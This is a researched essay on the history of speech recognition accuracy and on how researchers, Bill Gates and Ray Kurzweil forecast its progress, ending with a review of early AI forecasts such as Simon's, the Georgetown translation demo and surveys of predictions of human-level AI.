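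Many experts doubted that such a crude model could work. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that linguists knew that no natural language follows such simple rules, and that AI researchers expected to need much richer knowledge of meaning. They reply to both objections that the model only has to approximate language well enough to pick the right words.

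The other great advantage was automatic training, which meant people no longer had to mark where each sound began and ended. The training procedure starts with a rough guess about which slices of a recording belong to which states and calculates the curves and probabilities from that guess. It then uses them to make a better guess, and repeats. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) call the introduction of this procedure the biggest single advance in the field.

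In 1991 Juang and Rabiner reported that several systems based on hidden Markov models recognized 96 percent of words correctly with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. Harpy had managed 97 percent fifteen years earlier with a vocabulary of almost the same size. The newer systems were still an advance because they worked for people whose voices were not in their training data, while Harpy needed templates of each speaker.

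### Dictation and the cost of mistakes

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a transcript with what the speaker said. The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words spoken.

Suppose someone says "please meet Anna at the north gate at ten tomorrow", and the recognizer writes "please meet Hannah at north gate at ten to tomorrow". It has replaced "Anna", left out "the" and added "to". That makes three errors in ten words, a word error rate of 30 percent. The formula weights these errors equally, even though the missing "the" is harmless and the wrong name could lead the reader to meet the wrong person.

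At an error rate of 5 percent, a 200-word dictated message contains ten mistakes. Speaking the message takes about 80 seconds. If each mistake takes ten seconds to find and fix, the total is three minutes, which is no faster than a good typist could type it. At 20 percent, there are 40 mistakes and the message takes eight minutes.

The first dictation products suited people with a strong reason to tolerate their limitations. DragonDictate, released in 1990, required a pause after every word. IBM's MedSpeak, launched in 1996 for radiologists, was the first commercial product to accept continuous speech. Radiologists were good customers because they dictated similar reports all day, in a specialized vocabulary. Dragon NaturallySpeaking followed in 1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. It could keep up with 100 words a minute, but it cost $695, and a new user had to spend 45 minutes training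 it.

Baker led the 15-year development of NaturallySpeaking. Huang and colleagues write that his company succeeded by simplifying existing algorithms until they could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, then improving them as computers got faster, rather than by inventing radically better ones. Much of the delay between Dragon in 1974 and its commercial namesake came from waiting for cheap computing power.

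Call centers also used speech recognition. A caller choosing a city or a stock gives one of a limited number of answers, so a recognizer can do well without handling English in general. It could still be maddening, as in IEEE's example of a caller who keeps asking to fly to Boston while the system keeps misrecognizing it as Austin. The technology spread anyway, partly because callers preferred it to waiting on hold and partly because companies wanted to save money and didn't always offer a choice.

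### The plateau of the 2000s

Roger Moore, in *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction*, compared ways of entering text in 2005, counting the time spent on corrections. He calculated that recognizers for unfamiliar speakers needed to make one-fifth as many errors to compete. Error rates on individual tasks had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and at that pace this would take just over 15 years. But Moore saw growing evidence that performance was leveling off.

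In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) pointed out that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80 percent, compared with up to 98 percent for people. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had found no change in 2006. The US military research agency had moved its funding elsewhere, and the government's standards institute no longer ran its annual test of conversational speech. Fortner concluded, much as Pierce had in 1969, that recognition would need real understanding of language.

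The plateau was real, but Fortner overstated it when he wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference. One system of the older type, trained on 309 hours of speech, had an error rate of 27.4 percent on a test of telephone conversations. Another, trained on 2,000 hours, had an error rate of 18.6 percent. The second system also adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole improvement. The older method could still improve, but only with a large increase in resources.

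### What the deep network replaced

Researchers first tried neural networks for speech in the late 1980s. Vincent Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, calls what followed a "20-year dry-spell". The early networks had a single layer between input and output, and the computers and training methods of the time couldn't handle more. These networks didn't outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to justify replacing the mixtures, which engineers had spent years refining.

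In 2009 a deep network beat the older systems on TIMIT, a small collection of carefully labeled sentences. It replaced only one part of the old recognizer, the Gaussian mixtures, which had scored how well each slice of sound fitted each state of the hidden Markov model. The network took about 11 neighboring slices as input and gave a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model still handled timing, and the language model still estimated which words were likely.

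Hinton and colleagues report a test that isolates the benefit of depth. All the systems below transcribed the same telephone conversations.

| Part that scores the sounds | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 29.4% |
| The same, also given neighboring slices | 309 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 19.6% |
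| The same, after further refinement | 309 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, with speaker adaptation and repeated passes | 2,000 | 18.6% |

The shallow network did worse than the old method until it received neighboring slices of audio. Spreading the same number of weights over seven layers instead of one then removed almost a quarter of the remaining errors. The final network matched the best older system while using less than a sixth of the training data and a single pass through each recording.

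### Three years from laboratory to phone

The deep network reached the public quickly. In the summer of 2010, around the time Fortner published his essay, Microsoft researchers and George Dahl, an intern from the University of Toronto, tried one on recordings from the company's voice search service. The share of searches transcribed perfectly rose from 63.8 to 69.6 percent, a 16 percent reduction in failures. Rob Knies writes in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that Dong Yu, one of the researchers, was too excited to sleep that night.

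In June 2012, Microsoft used the method in a service for searching audio and video. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) describes the service as the first commercial product with a deep-network recognizer. That summer, Google put one into Jelly Bean, a new version of its Android phone software, and Microsoft's phones followed in about 2013. The method reached phones three years after its first success on a small benchmark and two years after the voice search experiment.

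Deployment was easier because engineers had to replace only one component. They could keep decades of work on language models and search, and users didn't need new devices. Phones already sent recordings to the companies' servers, which returned the text within a fraction of a second, so a company could upgrade every user's recognizer by changing the software on its own servers.

Google and Microsoft also got training data from the people who spoke to their services every day. Google trained its network on about 5,870 hours of speech, and used its old recognizer to label each slice of sound with the state it belonged to. Researchers at both companies had co-written much of the research, so neither company had to learn of the idea from a university.

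Voice search was also a good first use because mistakes mattered less than in dictation. Google's network had a word error rate of 12.3 percent on live requests, 23 percent lower than the best earlier system's. At that rate, a dictated 200-word message would contain about 25 mistakes, which is poor for dictation. Four-word searches would average about one mistake every two searches, and someone who got the wrong results could ask again.

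Smartphones, as well as better accuracy, led ordinary people to start talking to machines. They gave millions of people a microphone and a permanent internet connection, and typing on them was awkward. Apple launched Siri in 2011, before deep networks reached phones, and *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) credits it with popularizing the voice assistant. Even without deep networks, some kinds of speech recognition would probably have spread in the 2010s, though with more errors and to fewer tasks.

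Deep networks then made speech recognition practical in harder settings. Amazon's Alexa, released in 2014, had to pick out a voice from across a room, despite echoes and perhaps a television. VentureBeat's *Google has slashed its speech recognition word error* (2017) reports that Google's word error rate fell by more than 30 percent between 2012 and January 2017, and that the company's Jeff Dean attributed the drop to neural networks.

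Newer designs also did without the hidden Markov model. *Google voice search* (2015), by Sak, Senior and colleagues, described recognizers trained with connectionist temporal classification. In a version that spells words directly, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of audio, producing a sequence such as HH_E_LL_L_OO. Merging adjacent repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives HELLO. The blank between the two groups of L's preserves the double letter. Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the right word, so nobody has to specify when each letter was spoken.

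### Did machines match people?

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recognizer had reached "human parity" on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations between American strangers. The recognizer and professional transcribers both had a word error rate of 5.9 percent. The following March, IBM reported 5.5 percent for its own system but 5.1 percent for transcribers. Microsoft reached 5.1 percent that August.

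Whether this was parity depends on which people the machine is compared with. On CallHome, a harder collection of calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3 percent and IBM's best transcriber had one of 6.8 percent. IBM's machine, at 10.3 percent, did better than Microsoft's transcribers but much worse than IBM's best. Hannun notes that even IBM's three transcribers differed by almost two percentage points.

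Machines also passed people's scores on LibriSpeech, a benchmark of recorded audiobooks. But Hannun judged in 2021 that people still understood speech better than machines in most settings, and that further gains on these benchmarks had little practical value. Short, isolated recordings also deprive people of the context they normally use. In one experiment Hannun cites, giving a recognizer access to a user's contacts raised the share of names it recognized from 2.4 to 73.5 percent. A listener who knows the speaker's friends has the same advantage, which is close to Pierce's point in 1969.

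OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, showed that equal scores on a standard benchmark could hide large differences in accuracy on other recordings. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and whatever transcripts came with the recordings. On LibriSpeech, a standard test that uses clean audiobook recordings, Whisper had an error rate of 2.7 percent, the same as an earlier model trained specifically on LibriSpeech. Across a range of other recordings, the earlier model's error rate averaged about 29 percent and Whisper's about 13 percent.

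### Where recognition still fails

Results from 2025 show the same dependence on conditions, at a much lower level of error. Nvidia published these figures for Canary-Qwen, a recognizer that it released that July and that then led a widely used public ranking:

| English speech | Word error rate | Mistakes in 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings | 1.6% | 3 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 3.1% | 6 |
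| Business meetings | 10.2% | 20 |
| Company earnings calls, with many accents | 10.5% | 21 |
| Clean audiobooks, with added noise as loud as the voice | about 10% | 20 |

People dictating in a quiet room mostly no longer have to make constant corrections. But speech recognition still made more than six times as many errors on meetings as on clean audiobooks. People in meetings interrupt each other, sit far from the microphone and abandon sentences halfway. When Nvidia added noise somewhat louder than the voice to audiobooks, the error rate rose to about 30 percent.

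Accents have been a problem since the first phone assistants. Huang and colleagues mention early trouble with a British English recognizer in Scotland. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans, and found average word error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Systems have improved since then. The earnings calls in the table include speakers from many countries, but they also have poor sound and unusual company names, so their high error rate can't be blamed on accents alone.

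The shortage of data is greatest for languages with few speakers or little recorded speech. In November 2025 Meta released a recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no earlier system had covered. It got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of the languages. But character error rates are generally lower than word error rates. If 10 percent of characters are wrong at random and words have five letters, about 41 percent of words contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so fewer words are affected, but dictation in a language just under the 10 percent threshold could still be far from comfortable.

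Recognizers are also still poor at detecting speech they can't transcribe reliably. Huang and colleagues listed this among the field's main challenges in 2014, when a typical failure was to replace an unfamiliar name with a common word that sounded similar. Large models trained on web audio can even produce whole phrases or sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found this in about 1 percent of transcripts from one such model, Whisper. These inventions are too rare to have much effect on the average error rate, but they read like ordinary speech, so a doctor or lawyer checking a transcript can easily miss them.

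## What did people predict for speech recognition, and how wrong were they?

In December 1997, eight months after Dragon NaturallySpeaking came out, Roger Moore gave researchers at a speech recognition workshop in Santa Barbara, California, twelve statements about the future, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive". Beside each one they wrote the year they expected it to come true, or an X for never. Attendees at later editions of the workshop answered the same questions in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021.

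Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, recalls that the first group agreed not to publish its answers because the researchers worried about how funding agencies might react to such gloomy results. He released the answers eight years later, together with those from 2003. In the meantime, the public heard much bolder forecasts from Bill Gates, who then ran Microsoft, and from the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

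### Always about ten years away

The table gives the combined results for the original twelve statements, as reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023). The median is the middle answer, and "never" counts as later than any date.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | Share of "never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
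| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median predicted date moved eighteen years later. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was generally no nearer than before.

Part of the reason is that people habitually predicted things would happen in about ten years. The most common answers fell between 2005 and 2010 in the 1997 survey, and between 2010 and 2015 in the 2003 survey. When asked when voice control in cars would be as common as power windows, the five groups put it 10, 9, 11, 10 and 9 years away. One person in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25. The 2009 survey found no link between people's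 optimism and their years in the field.

But the median date moved later partly because respondents had learned from events. Accuracy on conversational speech had stopped improving in the early 2000s, and some of the imagined products now had competitors. In 1997, only 5 percent of respondents thought that booking flights by voice over the telephone would never become normal. By 2009, 37 percent thought so, and in 2015 several respondents explained that booking on the web was easier.

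### How late were the products?

The 1997 group expected six of the twelve events by 2010. In 2021, only two of the twelve had a median answer of that year or earlier. The table shows how the median dates moved for eight of the statements.

| Event | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most automated phone lines accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
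| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| People normally book flights by voice | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| TV captions are automatic and everywhere | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Machines match the average transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
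| A caller can chat for ten minutes without noticing a machine | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

The dates for the first three events slipped by 20, 19 and 15 years. However, the last column reflects the opinions of only 21 people, and other evidence suggests that some of these products were less late than that.

The first statement was that most new PCs would "have dictation on them, either at purchase or shortly after". Microsoft launched Windows Vista, with built-in speech recognition, in January 2007, according to a timeline on Moore's website (Moore, in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*). Taken literally, the predicted date of 2000 was seven or eight years too early, rather than twenty. Yet the 2009 group, answering almost three years after Vista, still gave a median of 2015. Most of them were probably thinking of people using dictation rather than just having it. The confusion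 began at the first workshop, where many researchers were sure that most PCs would have dictation but disagreed about how many people would choose to use it.

Voice recognition at home raises the same problem. Amazon began selling its Echo speaker to the general public in June 2015, eight years after the 1997 group expected home voice recognition to arrive, but the 2021 group still thought it was a year away. The telephone forecast was more clearly wrong. In a 2012 survey of call centers with automated menus, only 18 percent also used speech recognition, ten years after most were supposed to have it.

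A loose reading of a prediction can make a late event count as early. The respondents of 1997 and 2003 expected automatic transcripts of courts, parliaments and public inquiries by 2020, and the later groups said 2030. By 2011, Japan's parliament was using speech recognition to transcribe all its plenary sessions and committee meetings, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Speech and Language Processing Technical Committee Newsletter*. The statement doesn't specify how many institutions have to do this, so one parliament could be enough.

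The same goes for matching human transcribers. The 2015 group predicted 2030 for this, but the following year Microsoft announced that its recognizer had matched them on one set of telephone conversations. Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, came closer in January 2016, when he expected recognition to come very near to human accuracy within three years. A month earlier, he had also said that computers would understand people perfectly in less than five. Recognizers still do much worse in business meetings, so a forecaster thinking of meetings could reasonably have still predicted 2030.

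One figure for 1997 appears to be a misprint. For TV captions, Moore and Marxer give a median of 2010 and a distance of 3 years, but 2010 was 13 years away. The mismatch already appeared in their 2016 paper of the same title, which covered four surveys. Either the distance should be 13 years or the date should be 2000.

The distance is probably the mistake. Moore reported in 2005 that the mean answer to this statement in 1997 was 2031, and that one person had answered 3001. If about 75 people gave a date, the mean without that answer is about 2018, which fits a median of 2010 better than one of 2000. This also undermines Moore's finding that the predicted arrival of captions had moved from thirty years away in 1997 to only fifteen in 2003. The 2003 mean was also 2018, so that one answer accounts for most of the change.

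### The method that would never go away

Researchers made the opposite mistake about their own methods. From 2003, survey respondents estimated when most recognizers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. In 2003, 41 percent answered "never", and the median date was 2040. In 2009, 29 percent answered "never", and the median was 2033.

The deep networks that had their first success that year still relied on hidden Markov models, so they didn't immediately prove the skeptics wrong. But Google's newer recognizers of 2015 could work without one, and neither Whisper nor Canary-Qwen uses one. It would be difficult to count every recognizer in use, but the leading systems moved away from hidden Markov models well before 2033.

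Respondents were even surer that the simple language models used alongside hidden Markov models would last. In 2003, 47 percent thought that most systems would never abandon them, and those who gave a date put it at 2022 on average. Most respondents expected either a change within about twenty years or none at all. The median date, 2100, fell among the few very late dates in between, so it doesn't reflect a typical prediction.

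This confidence had a long history. Dennis Klatt of MIT said privately in 1987 that he didn't think neural networks would lead to anything. In the mid-1990s Fred Jelinek, who had led IBM's speech research, compared hidden Markov models to the wheel, the building crane and silicon, "all perfect machines for their tasks". But by September 2003, the general view at a conference in Geneva was that progress with current approaches was slowing. Three months later, at the workshop where Moore ran his second survey, a panel discussed whether anything was fundamentally wrong with hidden Markov models. So researchers could see that their method was in trouble, but many doubted that anything would replace it.

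Most respondents expected a replacement eventually, but they were wrong about how soon it would come. Their mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on specialists who see no successor to today's dominant method, especially when they have spent their careers improving it.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil had sold his own dictation software before he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, which predicted dates for many inventions. Moore turned six predictions from this book and an earlier one into survey statements, so the researchers' median answers can be compared with Kurzweil's dates.

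| Event | Kurzweil | Researchers, 2003 | Researchers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most text comes from speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Answering machines ask callers what they want | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between speakers | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| People mostly use computers by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
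| Pocket listening machines are common among deaf people | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

Kurzweil was badly wrong in predicting that most text would come from speech recognition by 2009. That year, 56 percent of the researchers surveyed said it never would. He was also wrong about virtual salespeople and about gesture and speech becoming the main way to use a computer.

Kurzweil did better on translation. Microsoft's Skype Translator went live in December 2014 and let people who spoke different languages talk to each other, which is all that Moore's statement required. By that standard, Kurzweil's date was about five years too early, and the date the researchers gave in 2003 was about sixteen years too late. But Kurzweil also expected people to commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, which took longer.

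Sources disagree about the date he predicted for listening machines. The survey papers give 2019, which looks excellent, because in that year Google released a free phone app that shows live captions of nearby speech. But Moore's timeline lists "listening machines for the deaf" among the predictions for 2009.

Kurzweil's worst misses were predictions that depended on what people would choose to do. Even when a machine can take dictation, most people may not want to dictate. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) raises two main objections that a lower error rate would not fix: an office full of people talking to their computers would be unbearably noisy, and typing lets people work without everyone else knowing what they are doing.

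### What Gates predicted in 1997

In his best-known forecast about speech recognition, Gates predicted that within ten years Microsoft would have "perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" to make them a standard part of the interface, alongside the keyboard and mouse. Techdirt quotes the forecast from a collection of his predictions, and Schreiber's *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* dates it to October 1, 1997.

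Five days later, Gates gave a shorter forecast in a talk in Florida. According to Microsoft's transcript, *Remarks by Bill Gates* (Gates, 1997), he said that speech would be part of the PC's interface within five years. "The demos were great 10 years ago", he said, but nobody had put together a good system, and he called the lack of progress disappointing. He believed that this was changing and said that Microsoft was betting the company on natural interfaces such as speech and handwriting. The month before, Microsoft had bought a $45 million stake in Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech company that collapsed in a fraud scandal a few years later.

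The five-year forecast was wrong. The ten-year forecast was half right, since Vista made speech recognition a standard part of Windows nine months before the deadline, but the technology was still far from perfected. At a demonstration for financial analysts in July 2006, Vista's speech recognition transcribed "Dear Mom" as "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all".

Moore surveyed researchers two months after these talks. They expected dictation on most new PCs by 2000, sooner than either of Gates's dates. But they were more cautious about the underlying problem, and thought machines would need until 2020 to match an average transcriber.

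Gates had been making such forecasts for years. In 1987 he expected serious voice recognition by 2007, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates*. His 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, quoted in Elon University's archive of predictions, predicted that computers would be able to decipher arbitrary sentences within ten years. Tilkov's *See BillG follow the DRY Principle* (2005) reproduces a mocking summary of his forecasts since 1997, with eighteen target dates from 2001 to 2015. Gates later admitted in an interview that it was hard to pick a date, but said speech would go mainstream "somewhere over the next decade", according to Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*.

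Some of his forecasts turned out well. In 2004 he said that speech would be in every device within ten years, and by 2014 it was on most new smartphones, though not in every device. But in 2008 he told students that within five years people would do more internet searches by speech than by typing, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft will focus on voice and touch screens*. That didn't happen, although recognition improved faster than almost anyone had expected.

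Speech researchers made a similar mistake about phones. In 2009 and again in 2015, their median prediction was that people would use voice for most phone searches and other information access by 2025. In 2021, the median prediction was 2042. The error rate had fallen a great deal in the meantime, so accuracy was probably not the main obstacle. In a 2016 study, only 3 percent of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public.

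### Which statements have come true by 2026?

Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as a dramatic increase in optimism, but only 21 people responded, so each makes up almost 5 percent of the sample. "Never" answers fell to 2 percent, which is only about six of roughly 250 answers. Far more of the respondents gave their names than in earlier years. Moore and Marxer take this as a sign of diligence, but it may also mean that only enthusiasts replied.

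One statement, meant as a joke, was that people would be off work with hoarse voices from talking to computers and would buy keyboards for relief. In 2015, 76 percent said this would never happen. In 2021 only two people said never, and the median date was 2070. Optimism probably did increase, because "never" answers had already become much less common in 2015, but the exact dates from 2021 deserve little weight.

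By then the list had grown to thirty statements, and the 2021 medians put eleven of them in 2026 or earlier. At least four are now true on a reasonable reading:

- New PCs come with dictation.
- Voice recognition is common at home.
- People can control household appliances by speaking to a phone.
- Deaf people can carry a listening machine in a pocket.

Two more are true of the leading recognizers, which have abandoned hidden Markov models and use deep networks for all their major parts.

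The other five predictions are harder to judge. Automated phone lines often accept speech and many broadcasts have automatic captions, but that may not be enough to count as "most" phone lines or "pervasive" captioning. The prediction that "all" mobile devices would have built-in speech recognition is false as long as anyone sells basic phones without it. The prediction of a millionth speech-enabled app means little now that a phone's keyboard can take dictation in almost any app. The last prediction, a first court case of its kind, requires a judge to reject a recording because nobody can prove whether a person or a computer spoke, so a dispute over a faked voice wouldn't be enough.

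Several events happened before the dates predicted in the 2021 survey. Translating telephones, expected in 2034, already exist. Phones from Google and Apple can already answer a call and ask who is calling and why, which respondents expected in 2030. Today's voice chatbots can probably also hold a ten-minute telephone conversation without being recognized as machines. In three consecutive surveys, the predicted date for this was 2050, and about a third of respondents each time said it would never happen.

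### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

Awni Hannun published his predictions in August 2021. He expected accuracy to improve less dramatically than in the previous decade, and warned that many of his predictions would be wrong. These scores are provisional because his deadline is still a few years away. The table combines his two forecasts about models that learn on a user's device.

| Forecast for 2030 | Position in late 2026 | Score so far |
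|---|---|---|
| Recognizers routinely learn from audio without transcripts first | Meta's recognizer for 1,600 languages did, but Whisper learned from audio with transcripts | Partly right |
| Most recognition happens on the device or close to it | Phones can take dictation offline, but voice chatbots mostly rely on servers | Unclear |
| Models adapt to each user, often by training on the device | Assistants use contacts and past requests, but most users share the same model | Not yet |
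| Sparsity, which sets most weights to zero, is a key way to shrink models | Developers more often store each weight with fewer digits, which he thought had little left to offer | Doubtful |
| Researchers stop publishing small gains on standard benchmarks | Public rankings still sort recognizers by word error rate | Not yet |
| Recognizers pass on more than a plain transcript | Some feed the sound into a language model as lists of numbers, rather than the graph of possible words he suggested | Partly right |
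| Machines do 99 percent of transcription | Probably true by hours of audio, since online video has so many automatic captions | Likely |
| Voice assistants improve only gradually | Chatbots hold long spoken conversations on almost any subject | Wrong |

Whether the transcription forecast came true depends on which transcription one counts. Google introduced automatic captions for YouTube in 2009, and no human workforce could have captioned all that video. Counting only paid work for courts, hospitals and publishers would give a lower automated share.

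His clearest error was to expect only incremental progress in language understanding by 2030. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months after he made the prediction. He argued that recognition no longer held voice assistants back, and he was right that the remaining problem was understanding, including the ability to keep a conversation going and answer questions on many subjects.

The 21 people who answered Moore's survey that same year came closer, with a median prediction of 2030 for the ten-minute telephone conversation. Moore and Marxer suggest that large language models had changed the respondents' minds. The transformer was already four years old when Hannun wrote, but he did not foresee how far engineers would take it.

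## Were forecasts in the rest of AI also too optimistic?

Speech researchers expected most products to arrive sooner than they did, and their own methods to be replaced later than they were. In the rest of AI, the best-known forecasts were all too optimistic. In the 1950s and 1960s, prominent researchers expected computers to translate Russian, recognize everyday objects and win the world chess championship within ten years, but each took decades.

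### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem took until 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s.

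In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for a grant-making organization, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources. According to a history he quotes, the first AI researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would apply to every other task that requires intelligence. But Deep Blue won at chess by searching through millions of positions, which did not help with tasks such as recognizing a cat. A forecaster who correctly predicted when a computer would win at chess could still have been badly wrong about what would follow.

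Simon also said that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defense is weak, because people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs they do relatively best even if machines were better at every job. The context does show that Simon expected machines to be able to do far more than employers would use them for, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

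### Forty years from the Georgetown demonstration

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated several dozen Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might well be translating several languages in important fields within three to five years.

The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. Each Russian word had only one or two English equivalents, and the program used code numbers attached to the words to select an equivalent and to determine when to change the word order. One rule turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general". The team knew which sentences it would show, so it could leave out any meaning that those sentences didn't need.

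A small vocabulary hides the hardest part of translation, which is choosing between a word's meanings. If a dictionary lists "pen" only as something to write with, a program has no choice to make. Adding the pen that a small child plays in makes "pen" harder to translate, because the program then has to decide every time which meaning is intended. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a reader understands "the box was in the pen" only by knowing how big boxes and pens usually are.

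Choosing the sentences for a demonstration hides how often a program fails. A program that picked the right meaning for 95 percent of words would get every word right in only about 36 percent of 20-word sentences, since 0.95 to the 20th power is about 0.36. If the developers showed only sentences from that 36 percent, the audience would see no mistakes.

The US government later asked a committee, ALPAC, to review the field. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who dismissed speech recognition in 1969. When Georgetown tried to produce useful machine translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In 1966 the committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". This forecast held up much better than Dostert's.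 Web users first got free, rough translations in 1997, about forty years after the dates he gave.

### The summer vision project

In July 1966, Seymour Papert wrote a plan for MIT's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. They would begin by separating simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from a plain background. In August they would move on to objects such as tools and cups. The final goal was a program that could name the objects in an image. Computers could not reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs until after 2012.

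Papert's summer plan covered only part of computer vision and wasn't a formal forecast, so the common retelling that he promised to solve the whole problem in one summer is an exaggeration. But he would hardly have given the job to summer workers if he had expected it to take more than forty years.

### Were the optimists typical?

Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contained no forecast of human-level AI. The famous predictions came from a few people, and not everyone believed them. At a 1961 panel discussion, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer.

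Some of the evidence of early optimism is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Researchers who had met the reporter said he had invented other quotations, and he also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

The mathematician I. J. Good was optimistic, and his predicted dates kept changing. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected a machine capable of transforming science by 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

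The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, suggests that other researchers were more cautious. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. By 1992, only the first group had clearly been too optimistic.

### What the collections of forecasts show

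*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. It reported that 34 percent of experts and 39 percent of non-experts predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and concluded that the experts had no special insight. It found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

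Their comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet error. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, they had used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, rather than whether an expert had made it. Good and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by occupation:

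| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working directly on human-level AI were the most optimistic. This could mean they know more, but people who think a goal is achievable are also more likely to choose it as a career.

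The collection was also far from a random sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the founders of AI, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded.

### Why early failures dominate the record

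A more basic problem is that, until the predicted event happens, we can only score forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. So every recorded failure is optimistic, whatever the forecasters' actual bias.

Suppose that in 1970, 100 people each predicted a different year for the arrival of human-level AI, from 1980 to 2079, and that it actually arrives in 2030. A historian writing at the end of 2005 would find that 26 of the forecasts had come due and that all 26 were too optimistic. But of the full 100, 50 were too early, 49 were too late and one was exactly right, so the group had almost no bias.

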